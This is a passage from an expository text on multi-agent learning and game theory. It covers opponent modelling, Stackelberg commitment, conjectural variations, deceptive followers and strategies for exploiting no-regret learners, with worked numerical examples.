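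The framework sets a maximum depth so that the models don't contain each other forever. A level-0 agent treats all other agents as part of the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and level-0 models of the other agent. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 models, and so on.

After each round, the agent considers every combination of a state s and a model m that it thought possible. It solves m to predict the other's action b, predicts the next state s′, and works out how the other's beliefs would change after each observation z that the other might have made. Finally, it gives more weight to combinations that fit its own observation o. If the agent took action a, its new beliefs are

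$$w'(s',m')\propto\sum_{s,m}w(s,m)\sum_{b}\Pr(b\mid m)\Pr(s'\mid s,a,b)\Pr(o\mid s',a,b)\sum_{z}\Pr(z\mid s',a,b)\,\mathbf{1}[m'=m_{b,z}],$$

where m_{b,z} is the other's model after it has taken action b and observed z. The last symbol is 1 if m′ is that updated model and 0 otherwise.

Each extra level multiplies the number of problems an agent has to solve. If agents consider ten models at every level, a level-1 agent solves ten problems to predict the other agent and one to choose its own plan, for a total of 11. A level-2 agent solves 111, and a level-3 agent solves 1,111. With two other agents and ten models of each, the totals are 21, 421 and 8,421.

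The individual problems are also hard to solve, because a plan has to name an action for every series of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 128 plans for three rounds and more than two billion for five. Practical methods avoid examining most of these plans, and can merge models of the other agent that lead to the same actions. But deeper levels of reasoning about the other agent still take a lot of computation. A level-2 agent also can't represent another level-2 agent, so two of them lack a "grain of truth" about each other, meaning that neither assigns any probability to the correct model of the other.

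### When no model fits

A type-based agent can become almost certain of a type that is wrong. Suppose the agent that expects tit-for-tat or permanent defection has been cooperating, but the other agent cooperates at random 70% of the time. Each cooperation multiplies the odds of tit-for-tat by 9, and each defection divides them by 9. After seven cooperations in ten rounds, the odds have risen by a factor of 6,561. The agent keeps cooperating and earns 2.1 a round on average, although defecting would earn 3.8.

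The posterior only gives the probabilities of the listed types relative to each other. To find out whether any of them is good enough, the agent has to check the most probable type against the data. Over 100 rounds against a player who always cooperates, tit-for-tat with 10% mistakes should defect about 10 times, give or take 3. This agent sees about 30 defections, so it should reject the type even though the other type on its list fits worse.

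Small errors matter more in longer plans. Wong and colleagues warn that inaccuracies in a learned model can accumulate with every step. If a model predicts each action correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts ten actions in a row correctly only about 60% of the time.

### Old data and sudden changes

A model that was once accurate can become out of date. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies has watched the mismatcher show heads 90% of the time for 1,000 rounds, and the mismatcher then switches to showing heads only 10% of the time. If the matcher uses the average of all past rounds, it will keep showing heads for another 1,000 rounds, until its estimate drops to 50% and it starts to show tails.

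The matcher can adapt sooner by discounting old data. Let x_t be 1 if the mismatcher shows heads in round t and 0 if it shows tails. The estimate is then

$$\hat p_t=\lambda\,\hat p_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,x_t,$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.99, the estimate falls below 50% after about 69 rounds, and with λ = 0.9 after about 7. The faster estimate is also less steady. While the mismatcher keeps to 90%, its typical error is about 7 percentage points, compared with 2 for λ = 0.99. Discounting suits gradual change, but it keeps throwing away good data when nothing is changing.

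If changes are rare and abrupt, the matcher can keep all its data until it detects a change. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues mention robot soccer teams, which may switch between prepared behaviours during a match. To detect a change, the matcher can keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 for every tails and falls by 1 for every heads, but never goes below 0. When the score reaches a threshold, the matcher concludes that the mismatcher has switched.

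| Threshold | Average time until a false alarm | Average time to notice a real switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 rounds | 2.3 rounds |
| 3 | 1,020 rounds | 3.6 rounds |

Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about nine times rarer and delays detection by little more than a round. The test works this well because the change is large and the matcher knows what to look for. A switch from 90% to 80% would take much longer to notice.

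The agent's own behaviour can also hide a change in another agent's strategy. For example, an agent that keeps defecting won't notice when a permanent defector switches to tit-for-tat. To detect the switch, it has to cooperate from time to time.

### A target and a guarantee

In 2005, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three requirements for a learning algorithm. It should earn almost as much as a best response would against any agent in a chosen target class. When it plays a copy of itself, it should earn almost as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both agents. And it should earn almost its security value against any agent. The security value is the most it can guarantee whatever the others do, which is 1 a round in the standard prisoner's dilemma and 0 in rock-paper-scissors. The algorithm must meet all three requirements with high probability within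 a reasonable number of rounds.

Their algorithm checks whether the other agent's behaviour looks stationary and plays a best response if it does. If its average payoff drops too low, it switches to the strategy that guarantees the security value. In another paper from the same year, they extended the target class to agents with bounded memory.

The target class can't contain every agent the designer would like to handle. Suppose it includes both grim trigger and an agent that always cooperates. The algorithm should cooperate with the first and defect against the second, but only a defection can tell them apart, and after one defection grim trigger never cooperates again. So no algorithm can be almost sure of doing well against both.

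### How much to risk on a model

An agent can also limit how much it relies on its model, based on how much it can tolerate losing if the model is wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the agent believes that the other plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the belief is right, always playing paper scores an average of 0.25 a round, but if the other agent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses 1 a round. Choosing each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent.

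The agent can play paper 20% of the time and choose equally among all three moves the other 80%. It then earns 0.05 a round if the model is right and loses at most 0.2 if it is wrong. This mixture does not use its risk very well, however. The agent still plays scissors 27% of the time, although scissors loses to the rock that it expects to see. If it plays scissors less and rock more, it can earn twice as much at the same risk:

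| Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 27% | 47% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 53% | 13% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response finds these better mixtures. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced it in 2007 for two-agent zero-sum games. The agent imagines that the other must follow the model σ with probability p, and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most. It then chooses its own strategy x to maximise

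$$p\,u(x,\sigma)+(1-p)\min_{y}u(x,y),$$

where y is any strategy the other agent could use. In the example, the agent should play all three moves equally if p is below ⅔, play two-thirds paper and one-third rock if p is between ⅔ and 8/9, and always play paper if p is higher. At exactly ⅔, the mixture with 53% paper is one of several equally good answers. For any p, no other strategy with the same largest possible loss earns more against the model.

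Johanson and his co-authors tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, using models of several poker programs. A best response to a program exploited that program's weaknesses but was very easy to exploit. The restricted responses were much more robust and still took advantage of the program's weaknesses. An algorithm that chose among several counter-strategies during play did far better with restricted responses than with best responses.

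In poker, a model of another player is often more reliable in some situations than in others, because some may come up in almost every hand and others hardly ever. Johanson and Bowling refined the method in 2009 by letting p vary. It is high at decision points where the agent has seen the other player act many times, and zero where it has no data. This lets the agent exploit the behavior it has observed without relying on guesses about how the other player acts elsewhere.

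Even when the loss per round is limited, losses can add up over a long game. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2012 that an agent can sometimes exploit others while keeping its expected total payoff at or above its security value. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and risks only what it has already gained from the other agent's mistakes. It has to count the gain it could expect from the other agent's move rather than its actual winnings, which might be due to luck.

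This is impossible in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move equally often earns 0 against every strategy, so the agent never gains anything to risk. If the other agent had a fourth move that always lost 1, each use of it would give the agent enough to cover its possible losses from playing the mixture with 53% paper for five rounds.

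## Choosing an action for the response it will bring

If a second agent will see the first agent's move and respond to it, the first agent needs to forecast the response to each of its own options. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm, the leader, moves first and another, the follower, responds. The leader works out the follower's best response to each of its options, then picks the option that will leave it best off after the follower responds.

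Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, firm 2 earns q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when

$$q_2=\frac{12-q_1}{2}.$$

If both firms choose at the same time, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to produce 4 units, which gives a price of 4 and a profit of 16 each. If firm 1 moves first and firm 2 sees its output, firm 1 can substitute firm 2's response into its own profit formula, which becomes q₁(12 − q₁)/2.

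| Leader's output | Follower's response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

The leader should make 6 units. This is a mistake if the other firm has not noticed the leader's choice and still makes 4, because the price is then 2 and the would-be leader earns only 12. If both firms try to lead and make 6 each, the price drops to zero.

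### The Stackelberg value

Sometimes the leader does best by committing to probabilities. Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites and loses 1 if an attacker strikes the site without the guard. The attacker gains 2 from a successful attack on site A, 1 from one on site B, and nothing if it meets the guard. If the defender always guards the same site, the attacker strikes the other and the defender loses 1. If the defender instead guards A with probability p and B otherwise, and the attacker knows p but not where the guard is that day, the attacker expects 2(1 − p) from A and p from B. It therefore attacks A as long as p is below ⅔. With p just under ⅔, the defender loses about ⅓ on average. If neither side could commit, the defender would lose ½ on average in equilibrium.

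The attacker has to learn p somehow. Work on security games usually justifies assuming that it does on the grounds that the attacker can watch the guards repeatedly before acting (Conitzer, 2016, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*).

The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn in this way:

$$V=\max_{x}\;\max_{b\in BR(x)} u(x,b),$$

where x is any mixed strategy of the leader, BR(x) is the set of the follower's best responses to it, and u is the leader's payoff. The second maximum expresses the usual convention that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. Here the value is −⅓, at p = ⅔. The defender can come as close to it as it likes without the convention by guarding A slightly less often.

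With this convention, the value is at least the leader's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, because the leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy and the follower's equilibrium strategy is one of the best responses to it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) extends the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the agents.

The guarantee depends on the leader being able to commit to a mixture. If Holmes had to announce his station, Moriarty would be waiting there. But Holmes could announce his 40/60 mixture without gaining or losing anything, because in a two-agent zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium payoff. In one round of the standard prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg value is 1, since the follower defects whatever the leader does. In the repeated game, a leader that commits to grim trigger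 can earn 3 a round if the game is likely enough to continue.

The follower can learn to best-respond without reasoning about the leader. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that when a leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, a no-regret learner faces a stationary environment and ends up best-responding. A leader can earn even more against some learners by varying its play, but Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that working out how to do so can be computationally hard.

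### Making a commitment believable

Once the follower in the duopoly has settled on 3 units, the leader would prefer to make 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. A follower that expects this change will not settle on 3, and both firms will go back to making 4. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an agent can therefore gain by visibly giving up some of its freedom, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it.

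A contract could also hold the firm to making 6 units. If the firm must pay an outsider 3 for making any other amount, the penalty exceeds the extra 2.25 it would earn by doing so. But the outsider receives nothing while the firm complies, so the outsider would accept a small payment to cancel the contract. A follower has reason to trust the contract only if the firm cannot quietly cancel it.

Another way is to change the leader's incentives. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) lists several examples from economics, including governments that subsidise exports for strategic reasons. Suppose a government pays its firm 3 for every unit. When the rival makes 3 units, the firm now does best by making 6, so it has no reason to cut back. Not counting the subsidy, it earns 18, which is 2 more than in the simultaneous game. If the rival's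 government does the same, both firms make 5 units and earn only 10 each before subsidies.

A leader that can rule out only some of its options may still keep part of the advantage of commitment. Suppose firm 1 can commit to making less than 5 units or at least 5, but not to an exact number. It commits to at least 5, and the follower makes 3.5. Firm 1 would then prefer to make 4.25, but its commitment rules that out, so it makes exactly 5 and earns 17.5. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, find that when the leader's options divide into ranges like these, its payoff always lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment.

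### Commitments that the follower may misread

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in observing the leader's move eliminates the first-mover advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which resembles a duopoly with two outputs per firm:

| | Follower makes little | Follower makes the normal amount |
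|---|---|---|
| **Leader makes a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader makes the normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, each makes the normal amount and earns 4. If the follower sees the leader make a lot, it makes little, and the leader earns 5.

Suppose the follower misreads the leader's output 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader makes a lot will treat any sign of normal output as an error and make little anyway. The leader can then switch to normal output and earn 6, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. The only equilibrium without randomising is therefore the one that arises when both choose simultaneously.

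*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* replies that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding mixed strategies. Suppose the leader chooses high output 99% of the time. A signal of normal output is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent when it sees one. If the follower produces little in 49% of those cases, and always does so when it sees a signal of high output, the leader earns 4.99 from either choice and has no reason to change its mixture. In a third equilibrium, the leader chooses high output only 1% of the time and earns 4.01. Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium to expect, though the paper describes one selection method that picks the equilibrium close to the leadership outcome. In Turocy's calculations, an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment survives as long as the follower reads the signal correctly at least three-quarters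 of the time.

In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show that in games with more than two agents, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a little noise, except when the payoffs contain special coincidences. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

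Charging the follower to see the leader's move has a similar effect to noise. A follower that is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay, so the leader goes unobserved and has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small charge can reduce the leader's equilibrium payoff to what it would earn unobserved, but that commitment regains its value if agents are not fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that followers are rarely that certain in practice, so they will usually be willing to pay something to look.

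It also matters whether the follower misreads the move or misses it altogether. In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the leader earns 7 by moving first and 6 if both agents move at once. The follower sees the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. If the leader went back to its normal output, it would earn 10 from a follower that missed the change and 6 from one that saw it. When the follower sees the output at least 75% of the time, going back earns 7 or less on average, so the leader can keep its commitment for certain and retain the whole advantage. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that the advantage can also survive in full when the follower chooses how much to spend on a more precise signal, though again only if the agents randomise.

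### Guessing the slope of a reaction

Firms that choose simultaneously may still believe that their rivals will react. In 1924 the economist Arthur Bowley introduced conjectural variations, in which each firm assumes that its rival will change its output by v units for each unit the firm adds. In the duopoly, a firm then expects one more unit to lower the price by 1 + v. It stops adding output when

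$$12-q_1-q_2-(1+v)\,q_1=0.$$

If both firms make the same assumption and the same amount, each makes 12/(3 + v) units.

| Assumed slope | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | True slope of the rival's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | −½ |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | −⅓ |

A firm that expects its rival to cut output by one unit for every unit it adds (a slope of −1) thinks its own output does not affect the price. When each firm expects the other to match every increase (a slope of 1), both restrict output as a monopolist would.

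The last column comes from solving the rival's condition for its output, which gives q₂ = (12 − q₁)/(2 + v). A rival that assumes a slope of v therefore reacts with a slope of −1/(2 + v). In 1981 the economist Timothy Bresnahan proposed that firms' conjectures should match the actual slopes of their rivals' reactions. Here this requires

$$v=-\frac{1}{2+v},\qquad\text{or}\qquad (v+1)^2=0,$$

so v must be −1. Strictly, the conditions then fix only the total output at 12, and 6 units each is the symmetric case. The Stackelberg leader is a mixed case, with a correct conjecture of −½ about a follower that assumes a slope of 0.

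More accurate conjectures can make both firms worse off. Suppose both start by assuming a slope of 0 and repeatedly replace that assumption with the slope they actually face. The assumed slope changes to −½, then −⅔, then −¾, and approaches −1. Each firm's profit falls from 16 to 11.5, 8.8 and 7.1, and continues towards zero. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) likewise treats consistent slopes as the fixed points of repeated conjecturing. But according to *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025), two firms with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjectures that can be written as polynomials.

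Critics object that conjectural variations describe reactions, which take time, in a model that does not include time. If the firms choose once and simultaneously, neither can react to the other, and the correct slope is 0. If they choose repeatedly, a single number cannot specify how soon the rival reacts, how long its reaction lasts, and how much either firm cares about later profits. When each firm makes 3 units, one could make 4.5 instead and earn 20.25 once. If the rival responds by making 4 units in every later round, both earn 16 from then on, so the departure is profitable unless the game has at least a 53% chance of continuing after each round, and the assumed slope of 1 contains no information about that chance.

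One answer is to treat the slope as a summary of what firms have learned. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) derives conjectures from biased estimates of demand, which depend on how sellers experiment and what they observe. For example, pricing programs produce biased estimates when they ignore rivals' prices. In the duopoly, if both firms tend to raise their test outputs by the same amount in the same periods, a firm that ignores its rival sees the price fall by 2 for every unit it adds. It then acts as if it had assumed a slope of 1 and ends up making 3 units. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023) also applies the concept to learners, each of which optimises against a model of the other.

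### Learning the follower's response by trial

A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs can try out commitments and watch the responses. Suppose the defender wants to find the coverage of A at which the attacker switches to B. The attacker strikes A when the coverage is ½ and B when it is ¾, so the border lies in between. The defender then tries ⅝, then 11/16, and so on, halving the interval each time. After nine trials the interval is 1/512 wide. If the defender knows that the attacker values each site at a whole number from 1 to 10, the border must be a fraction with a denominator of at most 20. Any two such fractions are at least 1/380 apart, so the interval contains only one of them, ⅔.

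With more actions, the leader's mixed strategies form a space with many dimensions, which the follower's best responses divide into regions. Within a region the follower's action stays the same and the leader's payoff changes at a constant rate in any direction, so the best commitment is at a corner of some region. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, describe an algorithm that finds these regions one at a time:

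1. The leader commits to a random strategy in the unexplored part of the space and notes the response. It starts by assuming that the whole space gives the same response.
2. It tests the corners of the assumed region, or rather points just inside them, because a follower at a border is indifferent and may respond either way.
3. If a test brings a different response, the leader finds the border by repeated halving, cuts off the part beyond it and tests the new corners.
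4. When every corner passes, it moves on to another unexplored part. Once the regions cover the whole space, it commits to the best corner.

If the leader has m actions, the follower has n, and L bits are enough to write down each of the follower's payoffs, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − ζ after a number of trials of order

$$n^2\left(m^7L\log\frac{1}{\zeta}+\binom{m+n}{m}\right),$$

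apart from logarithmic factors. The last term limits how many corners a region can have. It is 1,771 when the leader has 3 actions and the follower 20, but about 138 billion when both have 20. A better algorithm cannot avoid this kind of growth, because Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that the number of trials must grow exponentially in either m or n in the worst case.

A learner needs far fewer trials in games with more structure. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows that for a defender with n sites, the number of trials can grow roughly in proportion to n, while the best earlier method needed on the order of n³. If the defender uses no more of its resources than necessary, the separate problems for the n regions all have the same solution, so the defender can search for that solution directly.

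The follower may also change from round to round. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026), the leader doesn't know which types of follower it may meet, what their payoffs are, or how common each type is. The proof leaves out types that appear too rarely to affect the leader's average payoff much, and lowers the frequency cutoff as the leader's estimates improve. A follower can be a whole population, such as taxpayers responding to an audit rule.

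### Followers who mislead the leader

These trials are informative only if the follower responds honestly. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers that consistently behave as if they had different payoffs. For example, the attacker can pretend that both sites are worth the same to it by striking A when the defender covers A less than half the time and B when the defender covers A more than that. The defender concludes that the border is at ½ and guards each site equally often. The attacker then strikes A and earns 1 a round instead of ⅔, while the defender loses ½ instead of ⅓.

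By pretending, the attacker gives up about 2.8 over the nine trials, compared with best responses to the same commitments, and it recovers that amount within the next nine rounds. The defender could have limited its loss to ½ without learning anything, by guarding each site half the time.

A follower can find a good lie without much difficulty. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, show that in various learning settings the follower can always compute fake payoffs that are optimal or nearly so. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the follower reports false payoffs, observes the leader's optimal commitment in reply, and uses what this reveals about the leader's payoffs to work out its best lie. A leader that ignores the follower's payoffs and learns only from its own rewards can still be manipulated. According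 to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), if the follower knows the leader's payoffs and answers each action by a fixed but false rule, a no-regret leader will learn the best action against that rule, so the follower has in effect committed first.

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is for the leader to react slowly. If it waits D rounds before using any response, a follower that values each round at γ times the one before can gain at most

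$$\varepsilon=\frac{\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}$$

from a lie, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It will therefore never give up more than ε in the current round. To bring ε down to 0.01, the leader has to wait 66 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 917 if it is 0.99.

After such a delay, the attacker in the guard example has reason to lie only when the defender covers A between 66% and 67.3% of the time, where the two sites are almost equally attractive to the attacker. The defender can cover A slightly less than 66% of the time and lose about 0.34, close to the ⅓ it would lose if it knew the attacker's payoffs. Waiting also slows learning. The simplest method runs D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the leader's total loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this added loss in security games and some pricing problems by grouping rounds into batches.

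The remedy works because the follower is less patient than the leader. As γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) notes that earlier methods for learning a commitment efficiently assume a follower that either cares only about the current round or discounts the future more heavily than the leader does. A long-lived competitor may value the future at least as much as the leader does.

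## Exploiting an agent that is known to learn

An agent that knows another agent is running a learning algorithm can choose its actions partly to shape the data the algorithm learns from. Researchers call the first agent the optimizer and the second the learner. Unlike a Stackelberg leader, which commits to one strategy, the optimizer can play one way until the learner has adjusted and then switch to another.

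### What a steady commitment earns

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) first proves that, against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure a long-run average of at least its Stackelberg value minus an arbitrarily small amount. The Stackelberg value is the most it could earn by committing first. It can do this by repeating the Stackelberg commitment, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the response the optimizer wants.

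In the guard example, the defender can cover site A 65.7% of the time instead of two-thirds. Each attack on B then earns the attacker 0.03 less than an attack on A. An attacker whose external regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds can attack B at most about 33,000 times, so the defender loses at most 0.354 a round on average instead of ⅓. With a smaller adjustment, the defender would give up less in each round, but the attacker could attack B more often.

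The proof assumes that no action of the learner is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture of actions does at least as well in every case. If two of the learner's actions always give it the same payoff but one is bad for the optimizer, the optimizer can't give the learner a reason to avoid that action.

In some games, the Stackelberg value is also the most the optimizer can earn. This is true of zero-sum games, because a no-regret learner secures its own equilibrium payoff. It is also true when the learner has only two actions. When the learner has three, the optimizer can sometimes earn much more.

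### Half the game Top, half the game Bottom

Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game, in which the optimizer picks the row and its payoff comes first. The 0.1 stands for a small number that they adjust to the learner:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, whichever column the learner plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

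Now suppose the learner always plays the column that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Learner plays next | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
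| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – | 900 |

Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, the learner's best response is Middle. But Middle would have lost 1 in every round of Top, so it starts the second half with a total of -500. It gains 1 in each round of Bottom, so its total only returns to zero when the game ends. Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds, and the learner plays Right for the remaining 450. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round. In the published proof, the 0.1 shrinks as the game gets longer, which brings the average close to 1.

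The learner's external regret is zero. It earns 50 from Left against Top, loses 50 from Left against Bottom, and earns nothing from Right. Its total is therefore 0, and no single column would have earned more over the whole game.

The plan works against any learner that is mean-based. If σ_{i,t} is what action i would have earned up to round t, a learner is γ-mean-based if

$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T \quad\text{implies that it plays } i \text{ with probability at most } \gamma,$$

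and it is mean-based if γ goes to zero as the game gets longer. Common versions of multiplicative weights and EXP3 have this property. So does follow-the-perturbed-leader, which adds random noise to the totals and picks the highest.

The optimizer has to know when the game will end. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, Middle would take the lead and the optimizer would lose 2 a round. To restore Left's lead, it would have to play Top against Right for about 4,500 rounds, again losing 2 a round. In other games the optimizer can repeat its plan, because a mean-based learner's behaviour depends only on the differences between its totals. A series of actions that returns those differences to their starting values will work again. Deng and colleagues conjecture that with N columns, the best plan has at most N steps, either played once from the start or repeated as a loop whose steps may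 grow longer each time.

### Regret for each action separately

In the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, Middle would have earned it 450. External regret misses this loss because it only considers replacing every action with the same one. Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u(\pi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where π assigns a replacement to each of the learner's actions. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round goes to zero. The learner in the example has a swap regret of 450, because it should have played Middle wherever it played Right and left its other choices alone.

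Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. Over the rounds in which the learner played Right, the optimizer's actions average out to some mixture of Top and Bottom. Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, or the learner would have swap regret. A leader could therefore have committed to the same mixture and received the same response, so the optimizer's average in these rounds is at most about its Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to Left and Middle.

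This also explains why a learner with two actions is safe. It could have replaced both actions with the first, replaced both with the second, or swapped them, and the gain from swapping them is the sum of the other two gains. So if neither fixed action would have been much better, swapping them wouldn't have been either.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) that a learner needs low swap regret to hold an optimizer to its Stackelberg value. If an algorithm has a swap regret of R on some series of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value would give it. The game is rather artificial, because the optimizer needs 2^N actions if the learner has N, or about a million if the learner has 20.

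A learner that gets this protection by minimizing swap regret has a weaker regret bound. Over T rounds with N actions, standard methods guarantee an external regret of order √(T log N) and a swap regret of order √(TN log N), so with 100 actions the swap-regret bound is about ten times as high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* adds that the optimizer's advantage over a no-swap-regret learner can fade very slowly.

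Resisting exploitation can also lower the learner's payoff. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both agents are better off if the learner is open to manipulation. For example, suppose we change the three-column game slightly so that the optimizer earns 0.1 when it plays Top and the learner plays Left, and the learner receives an extra 1 whenever the optimizer plays Bottom. The learner gets this extra 1 whichever column it plays, so the payment doesn't affect which column it prefers.

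Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can then do no better in the long run than to play Top every round, which earns both players 0.1 a round. Against the learner that follows the highest total, the optimizer plays 500 rounds of Top and 500 of Bottom, which earns it 0.95 a round and the learner 0.5. A learner that doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs can't tell beforehand whether being manipulable will help or hurt it.

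### Private information and several learners

A learner may know something that the optimizer does not, such as how much it values an item the optimizer is selling. Mansour and colleagues model this private information as a random type, drawn anew each round, that only the learner sees. They show that even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type, an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

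Suppose type 1 plays X in rounds 1 to 100, and type 2 plays Y in rounds 51 to 150. Each action may be a best response to the optimizer's average play over the hundred rounds in which that type uses it. But the combination of X and Y occurs only in rounds 51 to 100, and it need not be a best response to the optimizer's play in those rounds.

Mansour and colleagues protect the learner from manipulation by treating a whole plan, with one action for each type, as the thing to be swapped. But with just ten actions and five types, there are 100,000 plans. Mansour and colleagues left open whether their condition was stronger than necessary. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) gives a condition, no profile swap regret, that is equivalent to being safe from manipulation in a broad class of games.

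With two or more learners, the optimizer loses even its guaranteed minimum. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each choose A or B and each earn 1 if they match. The optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence them. It earns 1 if the first learner picks A and the second B, loses 1 if they pick the reverse, and gets 0 if they match. It averages 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But the learners may repeat a cycle in which both pick A, then both pick B, then the first picks B and the second A. Each learner then averages ⅔ a round, as much as any fixed action would have earned, and the optimizer loses an average of ⅓.

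The two learners' choices are correlated over time without either arranging it. D'Andrea therefore defines a lower benchmark, in which the optimizer commits to a strategy and the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. He proves that the optimizer can get at least that much if each learner avoids regret about not having replaced any one action with another.

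Correlation can also help the optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of a marketplace. Even if every seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the owner may still gain by manipulating them jointly. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this when all the sellers use them. The sellers don't need to share random numbers or know the owner's payoffs, but their algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They prove that in general games, no such method can be fast unless there is a fast way to find Nash equilibria.

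### Misleading one's own program

Users can also exploit another learner through their own learning programs. Kolumbus and Nisan, in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study users who enter their costs or values into programs that then play for them. Each program minimizes regret for the payoffs its user reported. Users often do better by misreporting their costs or values, even though the programs are their own.

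One of their examples is a duopoly that becomes the one from the discussion of Stackelberg leadership when its units are rescaled. The price is 24 minus total output, and each unit costs 12 to make. The programs' average behaviour approaches the equilibrium for the reported costs:

| Firm 1 reports a cost of | Firm 2 reports a cost of | Outputs | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
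| 9 | 12 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 9.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

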